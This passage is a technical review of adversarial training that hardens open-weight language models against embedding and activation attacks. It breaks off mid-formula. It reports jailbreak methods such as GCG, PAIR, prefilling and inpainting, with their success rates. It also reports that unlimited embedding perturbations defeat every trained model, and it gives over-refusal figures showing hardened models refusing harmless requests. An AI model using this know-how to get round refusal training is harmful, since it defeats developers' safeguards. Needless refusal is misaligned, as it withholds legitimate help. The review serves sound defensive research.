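# Norm limits and unlimited attackers: testing the safeguards of open-weight language models against embedding and activation attacks

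## Released weights, activations and perturbation limits

An open-weight language model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes the term from "open source", which also covers the training data and code. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release models this way, while Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models are available only through services their makers run. Open models are close behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, equalled a benchmark score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. GLM 5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update, according to an October 2026 report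 on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

Before releasing a model, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests. But anyone who has the weights can change the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, while it runs. Some defences prepare a model for this with adversarial training, which trains it on inputs or activations altered to make it fail, and they commonly cap the size of the alteration. An attacker with the weights has no such cap. How much we can infer about a released model from success under the cap depends on what the cap was meant to represent.

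### From a prompt to a refusal

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, uses 4,096 numbers per token, according to NVIDIA's documentation. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token, mixes information between the tokens and outputs a new vector for each. The vectors that the layers compute are the model's activations.

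After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the probability of a whole response y₁, …, y_T to a prompt x as a product over these steps:

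p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_T | y_{T−1}, …, y₁, x)

Every factor depends on the tokens before it, so the opening of a response has a great deal of influence over the rest.

Language models learn to refuse late in their development. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a model that predicts the next word and continues a harmful text about as readily as a harmless one. Developers then fine-tune it. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, describe the two usual methods: instruction tuning, which trains the model on tasks phrased as instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes it towards responses that people prefer. Both methods change the weights and add no separate component to screen requests. The model refuses when a harmful prompt produces activations that make the opening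 words of a refusal likely. Carlini and colleagues also found that once the chat models of 2023 had begun a response with harmful output, they continued it without further pushing. An attacker who can alter the embeddings or activations may therefore only need to influence the first few tokens of the response.

Companies that host models often add separate filters that check prompts and responses, but someone who runs only the weights need not install them.

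### Threat models, budgets and the epsilon-ball

A threat model specifies an attacker's goals, access and resources. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that claims about a defence are often unfalsifiable without one. They also argue that attacks must stay within the stated threat model. For example, an attack that needs a change of norm greater than 1.5 does not refute a claim of robustness to changes of norm up to 1.5. This rule is fair, but readers of defence papers can easily miss that such a claim does not cover larger changes.

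A budget is any limit on the attacker. It may cap the size of a change, computing time, the amount of data or the loss of utility, which is how much worse the model becomes at ordinary tasks. Schwinn and colleagues want computing time counted as part of the attacker's capability. An attack's effectiveness within a budget is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a response judged harmful.

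A norm measures the size of a perturbation, which is any change that someone adds to an embedding or activation. The L2 norm is length in the ordinary sense. For example, adding the perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4) to the three-number embedding (1, 2, 2) gives (1.3, 2, 1.6), and the perturbation's L2 norm is √(0.3² + 0² + (−0.4)²) = 0.5. If the perturbation limit, written ε (epsilon), is 0.5, this perturbation is just within it. If ε is 0.1, a test that respects the limit would shrink the perturbation to a fifth of its size, (0.06, 0, −0.08). An attacker under this limit can move the embedding to any point within distance ε of (1, 2, 2), but no farther. These points form a solid ball called the epsilon-ball. An unlimited attack on embeddings or activations has no cap on the size of the change, so it could replace the embedding with (−40, 7, 300) if that worked.

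A value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the model's own vectors. A change of length 0.5 is a sixth of the length of (1, 2, 2) but only a sixtieth of the length of (10, 20, 20). It also matters whether the limit applies to each token or to the whole prompt, since sixteen tokens that each move by 0.5 together make a perturbation of norm 2. Image researchers mostly use another norm, L∞, which is the largest change to any single number. With 4,096 numbers per vector, an L∞ limit of 0.1 allows a change of ordinary length up to 6.4.

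### Where the cap came from

The cap, ε, comes from image classification. Earlier work had found that image classifiers would mislabel a picture after a change too small for people to see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) based its choice of ε on the precision of image files. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier ought to give the same answer for two pictures that differ by less than that. In the paper's best-known example, GoogLeNet changed its answer when every pixel was shifted by .007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image after the network converts it to real numbers.

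Such a tiny change can matter because a network adds up a very large number of inputs. Suppose one unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, and the attacker shifts each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by ε × m × n. With ε at .007 and m at 0.1, the sum increases by 0.0021 for three inputs and by 7 for ten thousand, though each input still changes by only .007.

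For handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed a much larger ε, 0.25, because each pixel there means roughly "ink" or "no ink" and people could still easily read the altered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues generalized this idea in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), where they define a set of allowed perturbations around each image and choose it to capture perceptual similarity. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues stated the assumption that a small enough change leaves the input's true class the same, so a classifier that changes its answer must be wrong. Researchers still work this way with images. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) reports attacks at five limits, from 1/255 to 16/255, on models that take both images and text. The lowest limit lets each pixel value change by at most one step.

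Even for images, these norms are only a rough measure of how noticeable a change is. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but for most images the change is enormous in any of these norms. The paper's larger criticism is that Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case of a real product whose attacker would need changes that nobody could distinguish from the original. For example, an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of subtly altering it.

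Better cases have appeared since. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attacker who posts slightly altered harmless pictures online so that a safety filter wrongly blocks the people who later use them. The attacker has a reason to keep the changes invisible because those people look at the pictures.

### Vectors that nobody looks at

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied adversarial training to language by perturbing word embeddings under a norm limit. A perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word, and an attacker presumably could not reach the embedding layer, so their training was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary". They used it to improve the classifier, and its error rate on film reviews fell from 7.39% to about 5.9%. They also had to fix the scale of the embeddings, because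 otherwise the model could have made the limited perturbations negligible by learning very large embeddings.

Their second premise fails once a developer publishes the weights, because the attacker can then reach the embedding layer. The first still holds, so the question is what a small change to an embedding preserves. It may preserve the text itself. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (June 2026) includes a check that matches each perturbed embedding to the nearest token in the vocabulary. At a limit of 0.1, the vectors had shifted measurably, but the nearest tokens were still the original ones. On this reading, the limit means that the prompt would look the same if someone translated it back into words.

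But somebody has to do the translating and care about the result. A third party who plants instructions in an email, hoping that someone else's assistant will act on them, may have to stay inconspicuous, but a malicious user who attacks a model directly has no need for stealth, a distinction Carlini and colleagues drew in 2023. With downloaded weights, the attacker is the user, and nobody else sees the prompt or the vectors.

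Schwinn and colleagues note that constraints also make a test meaningful, since an attacker with no constraint can typically get past any defence, and a test that every defence fails cannot rank them. A shared ε lets researchers compare two training methods, which is a decent reason to use one, though it doesn't show what attackers will do. The 2019 evaluation guide by Carlini and colleagues treats failing a norm-limited test as stronger evidence than passing one, because a model that fails under a small cap will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, while a model that passes may still fail against them. The same should hold for embeddings and activations.

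Someone who holds the weights is still limited by the need for a usable answer. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who streams a boxing match and distorts the picture to get past a copyright detector. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate a lot of cropping, as long as they can still follow the fight. Similarly, someone attacking a model can distort its activations as much as they like, provided the model still gives a coherent and correct response.

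### Text, vectors or weights

Auditors commonly sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as sending inputs and reading outputs, grey-box access as a limited view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access as full access to its weights, activations and gradients, including the ability to fine-tune it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) bases its three access levels for outside evaluators on the same division. For norm limits, it is more useful to ask what the attacker can write into the model.

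In a text attack, the attacker can only choose tokens, and the model looks up their embeddings. The attack has no norm limit, because the attacker may write any prompt, but it can only reach points in the embedding space that belong to real tokens. In a chat service, the operator also wraps the user's words in markers that the user cannot change. Searching over combinations of tokens is hard. In 2023 experiments by Carlini and colleagues, two automatic searches that could choose up to thirty tokens got toxic output from Vicuna, an early open chat model, in at most 8% of cases. But those searches were weak. On test problems built to have a solution, the better one found it 11% of the time. Text attacks have improved a great deal since.

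Some services let an attacker set a model's input vectors directly or almost directly. A model that accepts pictures usually converts each one into a series of vectors, which it processes alongside the text embeddings. Pixels vary almost continuously, so an attacker can adjust them, and therefore the vectors, by following the gradient, which shows how each small change to the input would affect the output. The same 2023 paper reports success in every case on every picture-reading model it covers. Carlini and colleagues set the perturbation limit ε arbitrarily high for these attacks, and measured the distortion afterwards only to show how little was needed.

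Other services accept embeddings directly. vLLM, a program for running models on a server, accepts them from clients if the operator enables this, and NVIDIA lists privacy and the reuse of stored prompts among the reasons to do so. The vLLM documentation advises enabling the option only for trusted users, although the danger it mentions is that vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program. An operator could at least enforce a norm limit by measuring incoming vectors and rejecting those that exceed it.

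An attacker with full access to the weights can run the model without an operator. They can write to the embeddings or to the activations at any layer, compute gradients, and retrain the model. They can also add a chosen vector to the activations to shift the model's behaviour, which is known as steering. Any code that checks the size of a perturbation runs on the attacker's machine, where the attacker can delete it. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) accordingly placed no limit on perturbation size when they attacked open models in *Soft Prompt Threats*, since they wanted to find the models' worst-case behaviour.

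## How models are trained against small perturbations

Much the same group of researchers also used the embedding attack to train models, this time with a limit on the size of the perturbation. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained to withstand small changes to its embeddings would also withstand text attacks. Training directly on text attacks was already possible but took a great deal of computation, so they used perturbed embeddings as a less demanding substitute.

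### One round of training

Adversarial training solves a min-max problem. Xhonneux and colleagues start from the form that Mądry and colleagues used for images:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in T(x) of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

f_θ is the model with weights θ, x is an input, y is the correct output and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. T(x) is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner part finds the allowed perturbation δ that gives the highest loss. The outer part then changes the weights to reduce that loss, averaged over the training data.

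For an image classifier, any wrong label counts as damage. Someone attacking a language model usually wants a particular harmful reply, so each training example has three parts: a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful reply ŷ. The inner search looks for the perturbation that makes ŷ most likely, which researchers call a targeted attack. At each step the trainer computes the gradient of the harmful reply's log probability and moves every number in the prompt's embeddings up or down by a fixed amount α:

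δ_new = δ + α × sign(gradient of log p(ŷ | x + δ))

Xhonneux and colleagues took ten such steps per example. The limit ε applies to each token's embedding separately, however long the prompt is.

The trainer then holds the perturbation fixed and updates the weights. In the method they call CAT, for continuous adversarial training, the loss has three terms:

loss = − log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y_u | x_u)

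The training loss has three terms. The "toward" loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely under attack, and the "away" loss falls as the harmful reply becomes less likely. The utility loss is computed on ordinary conversations (x_u, y_u) with no perturbation. Without it, a model can do well on the other two terms by refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues used seven ordinary examples for each harmful one. They also damped the toward and away terms beyond a cut-off, because models that pushed the away loss very low tended to stop answering harmless requests.

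Their other method, CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimization), needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, whose probabilities are written p₀:

h = log [ p(y | x + δ) / p(ŷ | x + δ) ] − log [ p₀(y | x) / p₀(ŷ | x) ]

The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², where β is a setting. With β at 0.25, the target for h is 2. At that target, the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful reply's under attack is e², or about 7.4, times the ratio the original model gave without an attack. Overshooting the target raises the loss again, so training does not keep making the harmful reply less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues credit this pull towards the original model with preventing the trained model from refusing everything. The frozen copy of the original model never receives the perturbation, because training became unstable when it did.

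### How they chose epsilon

Xhonneux and colleagues set ε, the limit on how far each token embedding can move, as a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings. They give 0.1 for Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini, 0.075 for Zephyr 7B, and 0.05 for Mistral 7B and Llama-2 7B. In their appendix, however, they list 0.3 for the CAT versions of Gemma and Phi-3-mini, so those two may have been trained with a limit three times as large.

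They treated ε as a training setting, like the learning rate, and did not derive these numbers from anything an attacker could do. They expected a longer search over settings to give better results.

To test the effect of ε, they trained seven versions of Gemma with CAPO, with ε between 0.00125 and 0.3 and β between 0 and 0.5. They measured utility with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They estimated robustness from the loss that remained after a strong text attack, where a higher loss means the attack was less successful. Larger values of ε increased robustness and reduced utility. The models ranged from one that was robust but useless to one that was slightly less robust than the original and slightly better on MMLU.

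The appendix gives the opposite trend, with MMLU rising from 0 to about 0.39 as ε grows. This is probably a mistake, because Gemma scores 38.9% on MMLU before this training, so 0.39 should belong to the model with the smallest ε, which training changed least. Even with the trend corrected, results from seven versions of one small model show the direction of the trade-off but give little guidance on how large an ε a developer should choose.

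Most of CAPO's protection comes from the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but no perturbations, the success rate of the same text attack fell by only 2.5 percentage points. It fell by 52.5 points with ten search steps and by 62.5 points with a single step, though the single-step model lost a little more on MMLU.

### Cost and results against text attacks

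R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defense), a method from early 2024, is an alternative that takes much more computation because it trains on GCG attacks. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly swaps tokens, using gradients to pick promising swaps and testing hundreds of candidate strings each round. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the model to compute one adversarial example, even with shortcuts, while their ten-step search needs 20.

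Over a whole training run, R2D2 needs about 165.6 million passes, CAPO 552,960 and CAT 234,000. The headline 299-fold reduction is for CAPO, while CAT needs about 708 times fewer passes than R2D2. CAPO needs more passes than CAT because all 64 examples in each of its batches are harmful requests that require a search, compared with 8 in a CAT batch.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models on 40 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the attack success rate. They attacked the models with GCG; AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm; and PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's replies. The table shows the attack success rate and the MMLU score before and after training.

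| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25 → 5% | 12.5 → 2.5% | 40 → 40% | 69.4 → 67.3 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25 → 0% | 12.5 → 0% | 40 → 0% | 69.4 → 67.2 |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70 → 5% | 12.5 → 5% | 27.5 → 15% | 38.9 → 38.3 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70 → 17.5% | 12.5 → 5% | 27.5 → 12.5% | 38.9 → 37.5 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5% | 65 → 0% | 90 → 77.5% | 54.3 → 50.7 |
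| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75 → 5% | 60 → 0% | 87.5 → 10% | 60.3 → 56.7 |
| Llama-2 7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5% | 10 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 43.2 → 43.0 |

Robustness to small embedding changes carried over to text attacks, most consistently to GCG and AutoDAN. PAIR still worked on Mistral and on the CAT version of Phi-3-mini. The claim of "up to 100%" robustness comes from the CAPO version of Phi-3-mini, and it holds for these three attacks. But a fourth attack, which fills the prompt with 64 examples of compliant answers, succeeded against that model 17.5% of the time.

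The MMLU column understates how much adversarial training reduces a model's usefulness. People usually run MMLU without the chat formatting that tells a model it is talking to a user, and adversarially trained models refuse much more often when that formatting is present. With it, the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217 of 5,700 MMLU questions and the R2D2 version refused 308, while the original refused none. Xhonneux and colleagues also wrote 40 harmless requests, such as asking for a story, in the blunt imperative style of HarmBench. The CAT version of Phi-3-mini answered 65% of them and the R2D2 model answered 42.5%, which shows that these models had partly learned to refuse a style of sentence.

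### Perturbing activations instead of embeddings

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, applies the perturbation deeper in the model. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a model into a part f that computes activations up to some layer and a part g that computes the output from them:

min over θ of the sum of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

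Their search was untargeted, meaning it looked for any activation change that made the desired output less likely. They reasoned that later layers represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, so perturbing those layers might trigger a failure even if nobody knows which input would cause it.

They also said that the threat they considered "is *not* an attacker that has access to the latent space". They perturbed activations to train models that cope with unexpected inputs, so the limit on those perturbations is not a claim about someone who holds the weights.

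In Llama-2-7B-chat, Casper and colleagues perturbed layer 4 of 32, which they chose by trying different layers, and trained at several values of ε. They also clipped every perturbed activation to the range of values in the current batch, to keep the search out of regions the model never uses. A single limit for all activations is questionable because some vary much more than others. They tried a distance measure that corrects for this and found no clear difference. They concluded that it is difficult to interpret the size of a perturbation or to choose it in a principled way.

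Their language-model experiments measured how well training stopped the model from producing undesirable text and removed eight planted triggers that made it produce nonsense. LAT removed the triggers better than embedding training on one dataset and worse on another, and in some configurations both methods entrenched the triggers further. The experiments did not cover jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

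In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested perturbations found by a targeted search. They started with ordinary refusal training, which uses toward and away losses but no perturbations. They then added embedding perturbations, following Xhonneux and colleagues, and after that activation perturbations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. A single search covers all four layers, but each layer has its own L2 limit, chosen with a sweep. They found that perturbing the four layers together usually worked better than perturbing one. The perturbations apply only to the prompt tokens, because the search and the weight update use different replies.

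The away loss here is −log(1 − p(ŷ)), which approaches zero once the harmful reply is unlikely, whereas CAT's away loss can keep falling. Xhonneux and colleagues had tried a similar loss and found no model that was both robust and useful, so the best choice of loss seems to depend on the rest of the set-up. To protect utility, Sheshadri and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the training of Llama-2-7B-chat. For Llama-3-8B, they penalized drift from the original model's predictions on such conversations, which generally worked better.

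They tested six kinds of request. Besides plain harmful requests, PAIR and GCG, these were AutoPrompt, an older search over tokens; many-shot prompts combined with GCG; and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. A language model judged the responses. The success rates for Llama-3-8B were as follows:

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and activation perturbations |
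|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The fully trained model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, but it still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues report no Llama-3 model trained with embedding perturbations alone, so the table doesn't show how much the activation perturbations added.

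The Llama-2 experiment does include that comparison. No attack succeeded more than 7.3% of the time against the R2D2 version, or more than 4.3% against the version trained with embedding perturbations only. Adding activation perturbations gave the best average robustness and took more than 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but training with embedding perturbations alone had already left little to improve.

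The choice of judge matters more than some of these differences. With HarmBench's own classifier as judge, GCG's success rate on the original Llama-3 was 59.6% instead of 19.7%. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the successes their main judge counted were false positives. The ranking of methods stayed similar under both judges.

Some later methods skip the search. In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, for example, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) train the model while removing the activation pattern that separates harmful from harmless requests. They assume an attacker with only black-box access.

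### The variants of 2026

MixAT, a 2025 method, adds text attacks to continuous training, and newer work uses it as a baseline alongside CAT and LAT. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, retested all three on Llama-3-8B with 100 harmful requests. GCG succeeded on 4% of the requests for CAT, 9% for LAT and 4% for MixAT, compared with 39% for the original model. These GCG results agree with those from 2024.

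Hu and colleagues then used a newer attack called inpainting. A diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text, receives a harmful reply and generates prompts that might naturally have come before it. The attack succeeded on 88% of requests against CAT, 94% against LAT and 77% against MixAT. The prompts are fluent text with no perturbation. The older methods protect the neighbourhood of their training prompts, and a different phrasing can lie well outside it.

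Their own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates 1,000 such prompts for each harmful behaviour, keeps the 16 most effective and runs CAT on those. Inpainting then succeeded on 32% of requests. At least one of five attacks succeeded on 36% of requests with DAT and 77% with MixAT, the next best method. On Qwen2.5-14B the rates were 18% and 75%. Some of this advantage must come from training on the same kind of prompt that the strongest test uses, although the requests came from a different collection. DAT also made Llama-3 more cautious, lowering its score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, from 0.66 to 0.46, about the same score as with CAT.

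Hu and colleagues also removed the perturbation limit from training by setting ε to infinity, both for DAT and for the CAT baseline they trained, to have one fewer setting to tune. Only the number of search steps, 20 or 40, then limited the perturbation. If their search takes the same signed steps as the original CAT, 20 steps of their chosen size can move each number in an embedding by at most 2, which is a distance of at most 128 for a vector of 4,096 numbers. The original CAT's ten much smaller steps could move a vector of that size by at most 0.064 in its 7B models, whatever the value of ε. Perturbations in DAT training can therefore be far larger than in the original CAT, but Hu and colleagues changed the loss at the same time and did not isolate the effect of dropping ε.

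Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, changed how much each training example counts, without changing the perturbations. Their method, WARDEN, can be added to CAT, CAPO or MixAT. Standard training averages the loss over examples, which can hide a few on which the model is still very vulnerable. WARDEN weights each example in proportion to exp(loss / τ), so a smaller τ gives more weight to high-loss examples. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. The last gets 25% of the total weight under standard training, 33% at τ = 10 and 95% at τ = 1. WARDEN's ε limits how far the weights can depart from equality and is unrelated to perturbation size.

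Across four text attacks on 40 HarmBench requests, WARDEN cut the average success rate against the CAPO version of Mistral from 44.1% to 20.6%, with almost no loss of utility. On Zephyr it cut CAPO's rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%, so at least part of that gain comes from the model refusing more often. Most of the other gains are a few percentage points on baselines that were already strong. Attacks succeeded 6.25% of the time against Zhang and colleagues' reproduction of CAT on Llama-3, slightly more often than against the untouched model (5%), but differences that small mean little with only 40 requests.

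He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, reduced the computation per LAT training step by 29.6% on average. They searched for perturbations on a pruned copy of the model and trained only a small correction to the model's activations, with about 0.01% as many parameters as the model. They tested classifiers rather than chat models. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, GCG changed the answer 97% of the time without a defence, 2% with LAT and 15% with their method. ER-CAT, another recent variant, adds a term to CAT's loss that comes from a theory of why adversarial training on embeddings helps against text attacks.

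### Which attacks these models faced

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests in which the attacker can only choose text. The table lists each work's tests and whether any of them changed embeddings or activations without a norm limit.

| Work | Limit during training | Attacks tested | Any unlimited attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | 0.05 to 0.1 of average embedding length (0.3 for two models in the appendix) | GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, example-filled prompts, an adaptive text attack, embedding attacks | Yes, as a check |
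| Casper and colleagues | Several values, one layer | Planted triggers, human-written adversarial text, altered images | No |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chosen by sweep, one limit per layer | Plain requests, PAIR, prefilling, AutoPrompt, GCG, many-shot with GCG; brief retraining for the unlearning models | No |
| Hu and colleagues | None, but 20 or 40 steps | GCG, PAIR, randomly scrambled prompts, repeated sampling, inpainting | No |
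| Zhang and colleagues | Same as the base method | Plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN, GCG | No |
| He and colleagues | Limited activation changes | Random tokens, GCG | No |

In a separate experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues came closest to testing an attacker who has the weights. They trained models to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then retrained each one for up to 20 steps on two examples of the forgotten material. This recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained without LAT and still recovered 59.9% in models trained with it.

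The only unlimited attack is in an appendix of Xhonneux and colleagues, who ran it to check that their attack code worked. A defence can look strong because it leaves the attacker with useless gradients, in which case an attack with no limit should also fail. Inside the epsilon-ball used in training, the trained models resisted embedding attacks better than the originals did. But when the researchers removed the limit, the attack's loss fell to zero on every model, trained or not, well below the level at which all the harmful requests got a compliant opening. They plotted the loss and did not judge full responses, so we don't know how useful the answers were. The result does show that CAT and CAPO made compliance harder to reach with small changes to the embeddings, but that larger changes could still produce it.

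## Why training on small perturbations helps against text attacks

CAT and CAPO, the two training methods of Xhonneux and colleagues, made text attacks much less successful, even though a text attack changes the model's input far more than the perturbation limit allows. The protection therefore extends beyond the epsilon-ball that the training covered. The evidence for how far it extends is mostly experimental, though there is also some theory.

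### How far apart tokens are

Suppose every token embedding has length 1 and any two are at right angles. By Pythagoras, swapping one token for another moves the vector by √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε, the largest perturbation allowed in training, to between 0.05 and 0.1 of the average embedding length for most of their models. A single swap would therefore be about 14 to 28 times as long as the largest training perturbation.

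Real embeddings come fairly close to this picture. *LLaCO* (2026) reports cosines between the input embeddings of eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with every embedding scaled to length 1. The cosine is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors that point the same way. The average cosine between two tokens was between 0.016 and 0.030, depending on the model. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so these averages correspond to a distance of about 1.4.

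Choosing a closer token than the average one doesn't help an attacker much. The average cosine between a token and its nearest neighbour was between 0.23 and 0.49, which gives distances of roughly 1.24 to 1.0, at least ten times a limit of 0.1. Two tokens would need a cosine of at least 0.995 to be within 0.1 of each other. A vocabulary may contain a few such near-duplicates, but swapping one for another would barely change the prompt.

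Assuming that token embeddings are at right angles overstates the distance between them in some models. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) finds that for almost all the models it covers, most cosines are above zero, sometimes by a wide margin. But two tokens of average length with a cosine of 0.5 are still one average length apart. Embeddings also differ in length, and two tokens of half the average length at right angles are only 0.71 average lengths apart.

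The gap between perturbation limits and the distances between tokens is also large in other norms. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared all 30,522 token embeddings of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, measuring distance as the largest difference in any single coordinate. The closest pair was 0.030 apart and the median distance to a nearest neighbour was 0.106, while their perturbation limits were 0.001 and 0.002.

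A perturbed embedding must move more than half the distance to another token before it is closer to that token than to its original, so it must move more than 0.5 if the other token is at distance 1. This fits the result in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* that perturbed embeddings still matched their original tokens. *MixAT* (2025) notes that perturbed embeddings generally correspond to no token. CAT therefore trains on inputs that nobody can type, and the text attacks in its evaluation use inputs outside the training set. GCG also appends tokens, whereas CAT's search only shifts the embeddings already in the prompt.

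A small perturbation can do harm comparable to a much longer token swap because the training search moves each embedding in the most damaging direction it can find, while a swap can only move it in the directions the vocabulary offers. A random vector of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions typically extends only 1/√4096, or 0.016, along any particular direction. If embeddings pointed in random directions, the best replacement from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama-2's, would extend about 0.065 in the most damaging direction. A perturbation of length 0.05 in that direction would do about three-quarters as much harm.

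This calculation is rough because embeddings are not random and a model's response to large changes is not proportional to their size. The lack of proportionality is why GCG tests its candidate swaps instead of trusting the gradient. But the calculation suggests how a tiny ball of perturbations could contain changes about as harmful as a swapped word.

### The evidence for transfer

Xhonneux and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 2B with CAPO and measured the loss that remained under an embedding attack and under GCG. The two losses had a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075). The researchers conclude that continuous adversarial training can be a reliable proxy for training on text attacks.

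The paper doesn't state how many models were compared, but the reported correlation of 0.9925 and p-value of 0.0075 imply four. With four data points, the p-value of a correlation r is exactly 1 − r, which gives 0.0075 here. Three points would give a much larger p-value, and five a much smaller one. The correlation therefore seems to rest on four versions of one small model, all trained with the same method.

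A correlation this high is also easy to get if the models differ a lot in how much they refuse. Some of the Gemma versions in the same experiments were robust but useless, and a model that refuses everything has a high loss under any attack. One or two such models among the four could produce most of the correlation, and we could then learn little from it about which of two useful models resists GCG better.

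The ablation from the same work is stronger evidence, because removing the perturbations from CAPO removed nearly all of its protection against GCG. In a replication by another group, *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) trained six models with CAT at ε = 0.05 and tested each against six kinds of text attack. Attack success rates fell in 35 of the 36 combinations. The exception was the GCQ attack on Llama-2, where the rate rose from 5.6% to 8.0%.

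Those models also became much less useful. Fu and Wang measured utility by having a language model compare each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. Mistral's answers won 91% of the comparisons before CAT and 16% afterwards. Some of its robustness may come simply from no longer answering anything well.

### A proof for linear transformers

Fu and Wang also tried to prove why the training transfers, using a much simpler problem in which the model is given N solved examples and has to solve one more. Each example is a list of numbers x with an answer y, and all the answers in a prompt follow the same hidden linear rule. The model is a linear transformer with a single attention layer and no softmax, the step that normally turns attention scores into positive weights. It first multiplies every x by an embedding matrix, much as a language model looks up embeddings for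 its tokens.

During training, an attacker can shift the embedding of each solved example by up to ε to make the model's prediction worse. The test attacker instead changes the original inputs, before the embedding step. It can alter the last M examples by up to ρ each. In this analogy, the original inputs stand for text and the test attack stands for an adversarial suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the average squared error under the test attack satisfies

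error ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

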